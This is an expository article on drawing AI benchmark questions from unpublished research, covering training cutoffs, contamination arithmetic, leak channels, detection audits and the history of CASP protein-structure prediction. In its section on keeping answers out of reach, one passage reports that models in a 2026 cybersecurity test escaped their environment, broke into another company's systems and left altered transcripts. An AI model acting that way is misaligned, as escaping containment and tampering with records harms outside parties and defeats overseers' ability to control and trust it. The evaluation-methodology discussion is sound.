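# Unpublished research as a source of fresh test questions for AI models

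## Why test questions wear out, and what unpublished research could add

A language model is a computer program that writes text using patterns from a very large body of existing text. Developers, governments and customers judge these models largely by test scores, but a score means little if the model's training data included the answers. This happens easily because developers train models on much of the public internet, where most test questions eventually appear. One proposed remedy is to take questions from research that scientists have finished but not yet made public, because the scientists know the answers but web crawlers have not been able to copy them.

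The question is whether unpublished research can supply test questions repeatedly, and well enough to track the strongest models as they change. Structural biologists have tried something similar with unreleased protein structures for three decades, and Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) put ten questions from their unpublished mathematics to AI systems in *First Proof*. Other evidence comes from controlled studies in which models predict experimental results, from scientists who tried AI on their own findings (with some disputes over what the AI had access to), and from tests inside companies. Rules on confidentiality and consent also matter, as do trials of ways to keep questions secret from the company whose model is being tested.

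### Training and testing a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the web. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model predicts each next fragment of text from the fragments before it, and after errors an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning), or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising others (reinforcement learning). Finally they build the model into a product, often with web search and other tools. The model can reproduce a passage that appears often enough in its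 training text because the repetition affects its weights, even though no stage stores documents for later lookup.

The training cutoff is the date after which no new material entered a given stage of training, and one model can have several. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a clear example because the institute releases all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a cutoff of December 2024 for research papers and other PDFs, September 2024 for mathematical web pages, April 2023 for papers from the preprint server arXiv, and March 2023 for Wikipedia. A mathematics paper posted to arXiv in early 2024 is therefore missing from the arXiv data but may well be present in another part.

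AI models are usually tested with benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some wider ability. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each item (one question with its answer and grading rule) is a sample from all the questions an examiner might have asked. If the model already has the answers to the sampled questions, its score doesn't show whether it has the wider ability.

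An old rule in machine learning is to train a model on some of the data and test it on the rest. A held-out evaluation is a test whose questions and answers the model did not see in training. The rule is hard to follow when the training data is the web. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, so much of the material was in circulation before the benchmark came out.

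### How contamination inflates a score

Contamination occurs when a test's questions, answers or close equivalents appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens. Crawlers copy the test's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems. Fine-tuning sets include questions of the same kind. Some practitioners deliberately add test items to the training data to raise their scores.

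Suppose a model can solve half the items on a 100-item test without having seen them before. If 20 of the items, a typical mix of easy and hard, appeared with their answers in its training data and the model recalls all 20, it gets those right plus half of the remaining 80, for a score of 60%. Readers can't tell from the published score that recall added ten points.

In general, if the true success rate is *a* and the share of items seen and recalled is *s*, then

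score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

With the same 20% exposure, a model that can solve 90% of items scores 92%, and one that can solve 20% scores 36%. Contamination raises weaker models' scores more, so models look closer in ability than they are, but their ranking stays the same if they all had the same exposure.

Real leaderboards seem to behave roughly like this. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on the original wording of test questions with accuracy on paraphrases, reasoning that a model with the skill should do about equally well on both. Small models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, on average. But the two wordings ranked 47 publicly released models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.997, where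 1 is perfect agreement), and no model moved by more than three places.

That is only partly reassuring. The 47 models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. One of the deliberately contaminated models also fell 17 places on GSM8K when scored on paraphrased questions, so a single developer whose model had unusual exposure to the test could still climb a leaderboard. An old public test may be good enough for a customer choosing between two models. But contamination distorts absolute scores, which are needed to judge whether a model can do research-level work at all, or how fast that ability is growing.

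The points a model gains from having seen a test can come entirely from recall. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test made up of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to the level of models that had never seen the test. The largest model had 344 million weights, far fewer than a commercial system, though the benefit from a given number of copies grew with model size.

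Training data can also contain test questions in different words, which are harder to filter out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for examples that pose the same underlying problem as a test item. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They then trained models on equivalents for part of a reasoning test, at roughly the rate they occur naturally, and scores on the test's other items rose by 10 to 11 points. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. Writing new questions of the same kind as existing ones is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

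### Which leaks an unpublished result would close

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the remedy that each one defeats:

- Direct: the item itself is in the training data.
- Derivative: the item is secret, but its author wrote it from a published document that is in the training data.
- Temporal: the item asks for a prediction, and the training data runs past the date when the answer became known.
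- Distributional: the item is new but follows a pattern that the training data covers thickly.
- Acquired: the model obtains the answer during the test, from the web, from files left in the test environment, or by breaking out of that environment.

They argue that keeping a test private only stops models from training on the questions themselves. A secret set of medical questions based on published case reports, for example, is compromised as soon as someone writes it, because models may already have trained on the reports.

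Unpublished research closes more of the routes on this list than an ordinary private test does. The source document is unpublished too, so both the direct and derivative routes are closed. The experiment or proof that settled the question has left no public trace, which closes the temporal route. The distributional route stays open, because a routine result in a crowded field may follow a very familiar pattern. The model can also get the answer as soon as it appears on the web or in any file the model can access.

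All of these advantages last only until a question is spent, meaning that someone has published or exposed it and it can no longer count as unseen. Ordinary testing can expose a question. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, and a developer that stores them then has a copy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because its private questions would have been subject to a data-retention requirement. Google DeepMind (2026), itself a developer, calls it critical that a model has not seen the test questions in advance.

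### From first finding to training data

Suppose a laboratory finds that one small mutation lets an enzyme survive at a much higher temperature. Several people handle the finding in turn before a model can learn it.

| Stage | Who has the answer | Use as a test item |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | A few people in the laboratory | Too early, since the result may not survive repetition |
| Confirmed result and draft | The authors, perhaps some colleagues | The best moment, if the authors agree |
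| Submission and review | Editors and reviewers too, in confidence | Still unseen, but the reviewers have no right to give it away |
| Preprint | Anyone with a browser | Usable briefly, on a model that finished training earlier and has no web access |
| Journal publication | Readers, journalists, other websites | As for a preprint, with more copies in circulation |
| Web crawl | Developers who use the crawl | Spent for any model whose training includes it |
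| Training | The next generation of models | Spent |

Many authors post a preprint on or before the day they submit to a journal, so confidential review does not keep their results secret, but others wait. Some results are also under embargo, an agreed period during which the people who have a finished result do not make it public. An embargo is attractive to a test organiser because it has a known end date and everyone involved has already agreed to keep the result secret.

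The later stages are easiest to see in Olmo 3. Its developers started their crawler from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million distinct PDFs, of which 108 million remained after filtering. The crawler does not bypass paywalls, so it might miss the journal version of our enzyme paper but still collect the free preprint. About a year passed between the cutoff of that crawl and the technical report on the finished models, so a paper from early 2025 had been public for months by then but was not in the crawled data.

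### Four sources of questions

Researchers can volunteer their own results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the research questions from two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write a paper of their own. They managed the engineering, but the original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Volunteers can supply almost any kind of task, because they did the work and are available to explain and grade it. A mathematician can offer a lemma, an intermediate statement in a larger proof, for the model to prove. A biologist can describe an experiment and ask the model what the result was.

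Manuscripts under confidential review are already written up, and journals and conferences hold a great many of them. Take away the results section and a manuscript becomes a prediction task: given these methods, which way did the finding go? If the data comes with it, the model can also try to reproduce the analysis and arrive at the same figure. The obstacle is permission, since editors and reviewers hold these manuscripts for one purpose only. (The two NeurIPS papers were under review as well, but there the authors themselves handed over the questions.)

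Evaluators can use preprints around the day they are posted without anyone having to share confidential work. They can collect new papers automatically and turn the findings into questions within hours. Abouzaid and colleagues describe one such benchmark, RealMath, which takes theorems with short, checkable answers from papers that appeared after a model's training cutoff. Evaluators can also set prediction and reproduction tasks, as long as the model cannot search the web.

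The internal results of AI laboratories and other companies may never be published, and could in principle stay unseen for years. An AI laboratory can ask a model to predict the outcome of a training experiment that the laboratory ran last month, or to redo the analysis. Companies with wet laboratories are probably the best source of troubleshooting tasks, in which the model receives a protocol (the written steps of an experiment) and an account of what went wrong, and has to find the fault. Their internal records include failed versions of experiments, which papers mostly leave out. However, outsiders can rarely check the answers, and a developer that tests its own model on its own results already knows the answers and has an interest in the score.

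### What "renewable" would have to mean

A supply of test items is renewable if new items arrive at least as fast as old ones are used up, and are of comparable quality. How fast items are used up depends on how the test is run. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed exam in which organisers keep the problems secret, freeze the submissions, run every model under one harness (software that calls the model, checks its work and assembles an answer), and then release everything. The release lets others check the grading, but it also uses up the whole set. A programme like this with 50 items every three months would need 200 new ones a year, plus spares for items that turn out to be wrong or leak early.

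Unpublished research is promising here because researchers have already done the most time-consuming work for their own reasons. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) shows how long that work can take. The task was to predict whether a new, unpublished method would beat an existing one, and expert researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours per idea carrying out the ideas to find the true answers. The 35 ideas yielded 33 usable items. The system got 21 of them right (63.6%), a result that coin-tossing would match or beat about one time in twelve. Using finished research would avoid most of those hours, but grading would still take time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one needed days of an expert's attention.

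Keeping the quality of test questions comparable over time may be harder than collecting enough of them. If this spring's questions are easier than last autumn's, scores will rise even if no model has improved. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that constantly refreshed tests complicate comparison over time, while a fixed private set makes independent verification harder. Running last year's model on this year's questions would help, if its developer still offers it. Researchers may well be most willing to contribute the results they care about least, so the questions could slowly become easier and less important even if their number holds steady.

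## When an unpublished result really is unseen: timing and leakage

A model can learn a result that nobody has formally published. The scientists may have presented it at a conference, a co-author may have asked a chatbot to tidy the draft, or an earlier paper may have come so close that little was left to discover. An item therefore counts as unseen by a particular model only if:

- the result left its authors' control after the cutoff of every stage of that model's training;
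- the model cannot fetch the answer while it takes the test;
- no public work already contains most of the answer.

### The timing condition

The first-disclosure date, *d*, is the earliest date on which any form of the result left its authors' control, whether in a talk, an abstract, a preprint or a chat with an AI system. Each stage of training has its own cutoff *c*: one for pre-training, one for fine-tuning, one for reinforcement learning, and another for every later update. The timing condition is

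max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ) < *d*

In words, the latest cutoff of any stage must fall before the earliest disclosure of any kind.

Suppose a conference put the abstract about our heat-resistant enzyme online on 12 March 2026, and the preprint followed on 21 September. The model under test has a stated cutoff of 31 January 2026, which refers to pre-training. Its fine-tuning data ran to 15 February and its reinforcement-learning material to 28 February. The developer released the model in June and updated it in August with material collected up to 31 July, without changing the stated cutoff.

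| Version | Latest cutoff of any stage | First disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June release | 28 February | 12 March | Passes, with 12 days to spare |
| August update | 31 July | 12 March | Fails: the abstract may be in the training data |

An examiner who compared the stated cutoff with the preprint's date would have passed both versions, because the preprint apparently came out more than seven months after the cutoff.

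If a model fails the condition, we can't rule out that it learned the answer, but we haven't shown that it did. Some disclosures reach only one company. If a co-author had pasted the draft into this developer's chatbot on 10 February, *d* would be 10 February for that developer's models and 12 March for everyone else's, and even the June release would fail.

In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) applied such a rule to biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, and dropped 95 candidates that had an earlier preprint. They also had to re-check dates from literature databases, because a record without an exact date may be listed as 1 January.

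### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

Developers usually state one cutoff date per model, but a model's data sources can end more than a year apart, as Olmo 3's do. Post-training data is even harder for outsiders to date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses advertised cutoffs to choose its models, but cautions that they do not rule out later material in the post-training data.

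Researchers can estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events and looking for the point where its knowledge drops. Anthropic stated a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the model's own answer was April 2024, while *LLMLagBench* (2025) found two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. It put Grok 3's cutoff at December 2024, a month later than the developer's stated date. A one-month error would exceed the 12-day margin in the enzyme example. Some developers, including DeepSeek, had stated no cutoff for the models in the comparison.

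Stating a model's knowledge cutoff too late is less dangerous than stating it too early. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and inflation figures. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer had stated. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. A test organiser who trusted the stated cutoff would have discarded usable questions but let in no bad ones. However, this kind of measurement only shows what a model retains about well-covered facts, not whether it read one obscure conference abstract.

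The organiser also cannot rely on asking the model whether it has seen a result. GPT-5 answered correctly on 61% of the facts it had labelled as unknown, where guessing would give about 27%. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as if on a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed (76% to 75%).

Cutoffs are still informative. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares forecasts on questions from before and after each model's cutoff, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). The models averaged 0.11 before and 0.24 after. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same questions, so the later ones were barely harder. The models' scores also worsened at a different calendar date for each model, close to its own cutoff.

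A safer limit is the release date of the exact version under test, because training must have ended by then. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark that includes recently solved mathematics problems, uses the release date when a developer publishes no cutoff. This works well for downloadable models, because a downloaded file does not change. But a commercial provider can change the model behind a given name. Qian and colleagues excluded one model because they could not verify which version they were being served.

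If nobody outside the laboratory has a result on the day of the test, *d* lies in the future and every existing model meets the timing condition, whatever its cutoff. This is the main advantage of unpublished research over fresh preprints. Testers still have to establish that the result has stayed secret, but the researchers who produced it know at least part of its history, whereas outsiders can't inspect a model's history.

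### How results leave the laboratory

An organiser would need to go through at least the following channels with the authors of each item.

- Talks and abstracts. Conferences post programmes, abstracts, posters and recordings, often months before the paper. Searching for the authors' names and the main terms of the result will find many of these. A seminar that nobody recorded leaves nothing to find, so the authors need to list their talks.
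- Theses. A doctoral student may write up the result well before the journal paper appears, and many universities put theses online. The organiser can search the university's repository for the group's students. The date on the title page may be earlier than the date the thesis became public.
- Grant proposals. Proposals are normally confidential, but many funders publish summaries of the projects they pay for. A summary is more likely to give the hypothesis than the result, though a renewal may describe both. The organiser can search the summaries, but only the authors can check the full proposal.
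- Code repositories. Shared code or data can give the result away in a table, a plot or even a file name, and the version history keeps files that the owner has since deleted. Angulo and colleagues point out that blocking AI agents from later versions of the code lowers their scores on some tests. The history is easy to search, but it dates the changes and not the day the repository became public.
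- Co-authors' chats with AI systems. Any author may have asked a chatbot for help with the statistics, a step in a proof or the English. No outside search will find this. Each author has to look through their own chat history and report the date, the provider and the account's data settings.
- Reviewers' chats. A reviewer who pastes the manuscript into a chatbot, whatever the journal's rules, discloses it without the authors knowing. Organisers have practically no way to detect this. The cautious course is to count the day of submission as the first-disclosure date, or to use results that the authors have not yet submitted.
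- Provider logs. A provider may keep the text that users send, including earlier attempts by testers to try the same item. A log is not training data, but the provider could later use it as such. Only the provider can search its logs, unless it has undertaken not to keep any.
- Earlier papers by the same group. These are the easiest to find and the hardest to judge, because someone has to decide how much of the answer they give away. Critics raised this objection to an AI system's much-publicised hypothesis about the tails of phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

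Chatbot conversations are probably the fastest-growing route by which unpublished results could leak. In August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, according to *AI in math* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The figure covers only disclosed use, and the chats involved may never have entered any training data. But an organiser who collects 50 mathematical results should now expect several of them to have passed through a chatbot.

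Yao and colleagues found that the published solutions to 55 of the 110 recently solved problems in their benchmark credit an AI system with the key mathematics. They argue that a later model from the same developer has in effect seen such a solution, even if the model's cutoff predates it. They therefore filter the problems separately for each model. With a cutoff of 30 June 2026, their main set of 40 solved problems shrinks to 15 for OpenAI's models, 30 for Anthropic's, and 32 for models from developers with no part in the solutions.

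### Keeping the answer out of reach during the test

A web search won't find a secret result, but it may find a forgotten abstract, and it will find a preprint posted during the test. Yao and colleagues measured how much web access can matter by giving seven AI agents the 40 solved problems and accepting only formal proofs that two independent programs had checked. No agent solved more than 7 problems without the web, but the best solved 27 with it. Across all the web runs, 167 of the 181 successes came from attempts that had fetched a published solution.

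Filtering search results by date reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed a date filter still stated a fact from after the permitted date. At that rate, if leaks were independent, an agent that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one, though most leaks would probably be irrelevant to its question. Li and colleagues used a narrower set of databases, re-checked every date and blocked the source paper. None of the 8,071 records their tools returned was dated after the cutoff.

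A simpler approach is to remove network access. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave its agents an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 and no internet connection. The agents can then look up known results, as a mathematician would, without finding the new one.

Even isolation can fail if the model is capable enough. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a cybersecurity test for OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and investigators found altered transcripts, so the test record was not reliable evidence either. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping the answers on a machine with no connection to the test.

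### How much exposure raises a score

If an item leaks, the damage depends on how often the model saw it and what it had to remember. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment. In each task, a model picked one of four values to complete a small program. The right value was arbitrarily linked to a code word. Nothing in the task revealed this link, so a model that had never seen it could only guess.

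Singh created 2,048 such tasks in two programming languages and split them in half. He then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model got two adapters per language. One was trained on the links for half the tasks, 64 times each, and the other on the links for the other half. Every task therefore had an exposed and an unexposed score from the same underlying model, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out.

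Across 589,824 answers, exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points. The largest rise was Gemma's, from 25.0% to 35.7%, and the smallest was Mistral's. By the formula in the previous section, Gemma recalled about 14% of the links it had seen and Mistral about 4%, so both models failed to use most of what they had seen. These effect sizes depend on the set-up, which applied the adapters at well below full strength, and Singh does not present them as an estimate of the effect of ordinary web leakage.

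Singh's models still gained 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the names of the data fields. In contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost all their gains when the wording or the numbers changed. The results probably differ because of what the models had learned. Schaeffer's small models had memorised whole worked solutions, while Singh's had learned a single link that was still correct after the rewording.

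A leaked scientific finding is usually one short fact, such as "This mutation makes the enzyme more heat-resistant." Rewording the question offers little protection, because the same fact still answers it. Long proofs may be safer, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that recall weakened as solutions got longer. They also found that further training on fresh text diluted the effect of leaked copies, so one conference abstract among trillions of words may matter very little. However, nobody has measured this for research findings in a commercial model.

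### Whether testers can detect exposure afterwards

Detection methods look for signs that a text is unusually familiar to a model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models for which enough was known about the training data to check the verdicts. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

The methods failed in different ways. LLM Dataset Inference compares the probabilities a model gives to the suspect texts with those for similar texts it has definitely not seen. It raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style or subject. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison texts, but 2,000 samples were too few to make convincing ones. CoDeC checks whether showing the model other examples from the same test makes it less confident, but it gave similar results for parts of a test that the model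 had and had not trained on.

A test built from unpublished research would have far fewer than 2,000 items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rule of thumb for the smallest share of exposed items that an audit can expect to detect:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the signal strength, defined as the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items divided by the spread of its scores on unseen ones. The constant is set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real exposure. With 50 items and a signal of 0.5, about 70% of the items would have to be contaminated before the audit was likely to detect it. With 1,000 items, 16% would be enough. This is a rough guide, because in the paper's trials the sample sizes prescribed by the rule failed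 in all nine cases that met the validity checks.

Another approach is to show the model the start of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. This produces false alarms when little is left to complete. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports exact completions for 8.6% of problems that the models could not have seen, when 80% of the text was shown. A failed completion is also weak evidence that a question is unseen, because models fine-tuned from heavily flagged ones showed almost no recall. The method would also miss a model that learned an unpublished finding from a talk abstract, because that model has never seen the examiner's question.

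Dated records of who had the result and when are therefore better evidence than any test of the model. Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a short form on contamination, in which "unknown" is an acceptable entry. Their coders reviewed 41 documents about AI evaluation and found none that dealt with all five types of leak the paper lists, although the coders often disagreed on individual entries.

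### When the answer is nearly public

Nearby-answer leakage occurs when an answer is unpublished but public work already contains most of it. This can happen even if the answer was kept secret and postdates the model's training cutoff. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff, without data or search. It reported 85% of the findings as unknown. Yet where a paper had found an effect, the model got both the direction and the statistical significance right 83% of the time.

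Leaked copies of the papers probably don't explain the model's success. If it had seen early versions, it should have done best on the papers closest to its cutoff, but its success rate was about the same for July, August and September. It did best on heavily studied data, such as a Chinese survey of older adults (93%), and worst on genetic studies, whose methods vary more (62%). It matched only 16% of null findings. About 94% of the scored papers found an effect, so a guesser who always predicts one usually has to get only the direction right.

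Whether this kind of success is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to show. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao spoke of "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature", which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research-level mathematics. They add that it can be hard to place a solution on this spectrum, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed.

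AI has helped both to solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and to find existing solutions to them. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find forgotten published solutions to nine problems that a website had listed as open. Another AI-assisted search of 700 "open" problems produced 13 results, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this count mixes new solutions with ones found in the literature. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is a different ability from constructing one. Researchers with an unpublished result can be just as wrong as the website about whether it is new.

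A published conclusion close to the answer is a flaw in a research test if the model can get full marks by restating or slightly adapting it. The question is still fair if the difficulty lies in choosing and combining pieces that were available to everyone, because much of research consists of this. Suppose an earlier paper showed that the same mutation stabilises a closely related enzyme. Asking whether it also stabilises ours tests very little, but asking which of twelve candidate mutations works best, when the paper covered only one, requires further reasoning. To check a question, a specialist outside the group could read the nearest papers and write down what the model would still have to work out before anyone runs the test.

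Li and colleagues used a stricter filter, removing findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted from the question alone. After this and a further review, only 35 of the 2,131 papers remained, and 25 became test tasks. Even on those tasks, models had pass rates of 24% to 51% without data, compared with 56% to 95% with data and tools. The gap between the two conditions is a better measure of a model's ability to analyse data than the higher score. Keeping only what one model failed to predict also gives the test a larger share of surprising results than research normally produces, and some of those may be surprising because they are wrong.

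## Three decades of blind prediction on unpublished protein structures

Structural biologists avoid the problem of unreliable training cutoffs by collecting every prediction before the answer becomes public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. The sequence of amino acids is fairly easy to find, but finding the shape can take months of experiments, usually with X-ray crystallography, electron microscopy of a frozen sample (cryo-EM), or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Researchers then deposit the structure, as a list of atomic coordinates, in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

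For a while, then, one laboratory has a structure, or is about to have it, and the public does not. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has used this interval to test predictions every two years since 1994. Its organisers publish the protein's sequence, research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental result. CASP tests specialised prediction programs and the people who run them, not general language models, but its 16 completed rounds show how a supply of unpublished answers holds up over decades.

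### One target, step by step

CASP calls each structure to be predicted a target. Suppose a laboratory has worked out how an antibody attaches to a protein on the surface of a virus. The structure could have followed this path in the 2026 round, CASP17. The June and July dates are invented, but the rules come from CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* and its description of the round (CASP, 2026).

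- 1 June: the laboratory sends in the sequences and the date on which it expects to publish. It does not have to send the structure. The organisers reply within three days, and if they accept the target they ask the laboratory to block public access to any structural information about it.
- 8 June: the organisers publish the sequences, at first without revealing how many copies of each protein the complex contains. They later release the target again with that information.
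- 29 June: predictions close. The window is two to four weeks, depending on the target.
- 1 July: the laboratory may now publish, because predictions have closed and a month has passed since submission.
- 1 September: the experimental coordinates are due. The assessors, who may not compete in the area they judge, compare the predictions with them.
- End of November: the organisers would like to show the structure to the groups that predicted it, shortly before the round's conference. The laboratory can refuse and keep the coordinates confidential.
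- The following year: the assessments appear in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*.

The hold must last at least four weeks from submission. Until predictions close, the laboratory may not post a preprint, put a picture of the structure on a web page or describe it in a conference abstract. An easier alternative for a researcher who is depositing a structure in the PDB anyway is to mark it as a "CASP target" on the submission form. The PDB then notifies CASP and holds the structure back, currently for eight weeks.

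A laboratory that submits directly can withhold the structure until after predictions close, so the organisers cannot leak it before then. Because groups send in predictions rather than their programs, CASP never has to give the answers to the developer of a program under test.

### Scoring a prediction

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007), in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction center*, describe. A computer lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and finds the largest percentage of amino acids that it can place within a set distance of their true positions. It does this separately for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and takes the average:

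GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction scores 70 if 40% of its amino acids are within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Scoring takes no human judgement, which matters when a single round receives over 63,000 predictions, as CASP7 did in 2006.

The score still needs interpretation. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* (Alexander, Durairaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that the laboratory that supplied a fruit-fly protein suspects a floppy loop capped the possible score at 70 to 76. The laboratory would have drawn the same biological conclusions from the best models as from its own experiment. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had the contact between an antibody and a viral protein almost exactly right but was off by an average of nearly 6 Å overall, because the antibody has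 a flexible hinge. CASP therefore lets its assessors add other measures, and for the hardest proteins in CASP7 they made the final ranking by eye.

The experimental structures used as answers can also be wrong. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 round, CASP16, an assessor used the predictions to suggest possible improvements to three of them. Some answers now also depend partly on prediction. One CASP15 laboratory could not interpret its X-ray data for a bacterial protein using the known structures of related proteins, and succeeded only by starting from a model in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction program. The X-ray data still constrained the resulting structure, but it was not fully independent of the methods being tested.

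### Leaks, holds and lost targets

In CASP6, in 2004, the organisers had to cancel 11 targets, and leaks of structural information were a particular problem. In CASP7 they cancelled only 4 of 104 because of early release. Between the two rounds, the PDB had agreed to a formal hold on structures from the largest contributors. The hold lasted three weeks according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) and four according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The organisers had also cut the usual prediction window to about three weeks, which left less time for leaks, so the improvement can't be credited to the hold alone. CASP17 planned to shorten the window again for RNA and DNA, where some laboratories can obtain structures very quickly.

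For difficult proteins, CASP7 also set two deadlines, a soft one at three weeks and a hard one later. The organisers encouraged groups to submit by the first and revise by the second, so that if the structure leaked in between, the assessors could still use the earlier predictions. The assessors needed this simple safeguard only once. A test of AI models could likewise record a first set of answers early.

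By CASP15, in 2022, leaks were apparently no longer the main reason for losing targets. Laboratories offered 103 targets, the organisers released 98, and the assessors judged 93. The other five were cancelled because the laboratories still had no structure when the evaluation began. CASP accepts targets that laboratories expect to solve soon, which provides more targets, but some are not solved in time. A programme that accepted only finished results would avoid this loss.

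### Where the structures come from

CASP collected 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds, or about 81 per round, according to its 2026 call for targets. This was hard at first because the organisers had to write to individual laboratories around the world. Most laboratories could offer only one structure, and some of those structures were not solved in time.

Structural genomics centres, which were laboratories set up to determine protein structures in bulk, changed this. Many of them depended on the Protein Structure Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2000. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* reports that the initiative had produced over 4,800 structures by the end of its second phase. Structural genomics centres supplied more than half the targets in CASP6 and the vast majority in CASP7, when four of them submitted at least 20 sequences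 each and CASP first reached its goal of 100 targets. *Some of the most interesting CASP11 targets* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2015) reports that they still provided 56 of the 100 targets in CASP11, in 2014.

Then the NIH ended the initiative. An advisory council had concluded that it was successful but had run its course, according to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, and the decision pleased researchers who wanted more small grants. The next round, CASP12, had 77 regular targets, five of which repeated earlier ones, according to *Conservation of binding properties in protein models*. Another 21 still had no structure in the PDB in March 2020, almost four years later. Some of the laboratories studying them may never have finished the work, and others may have kept their results private, as CASP allows.

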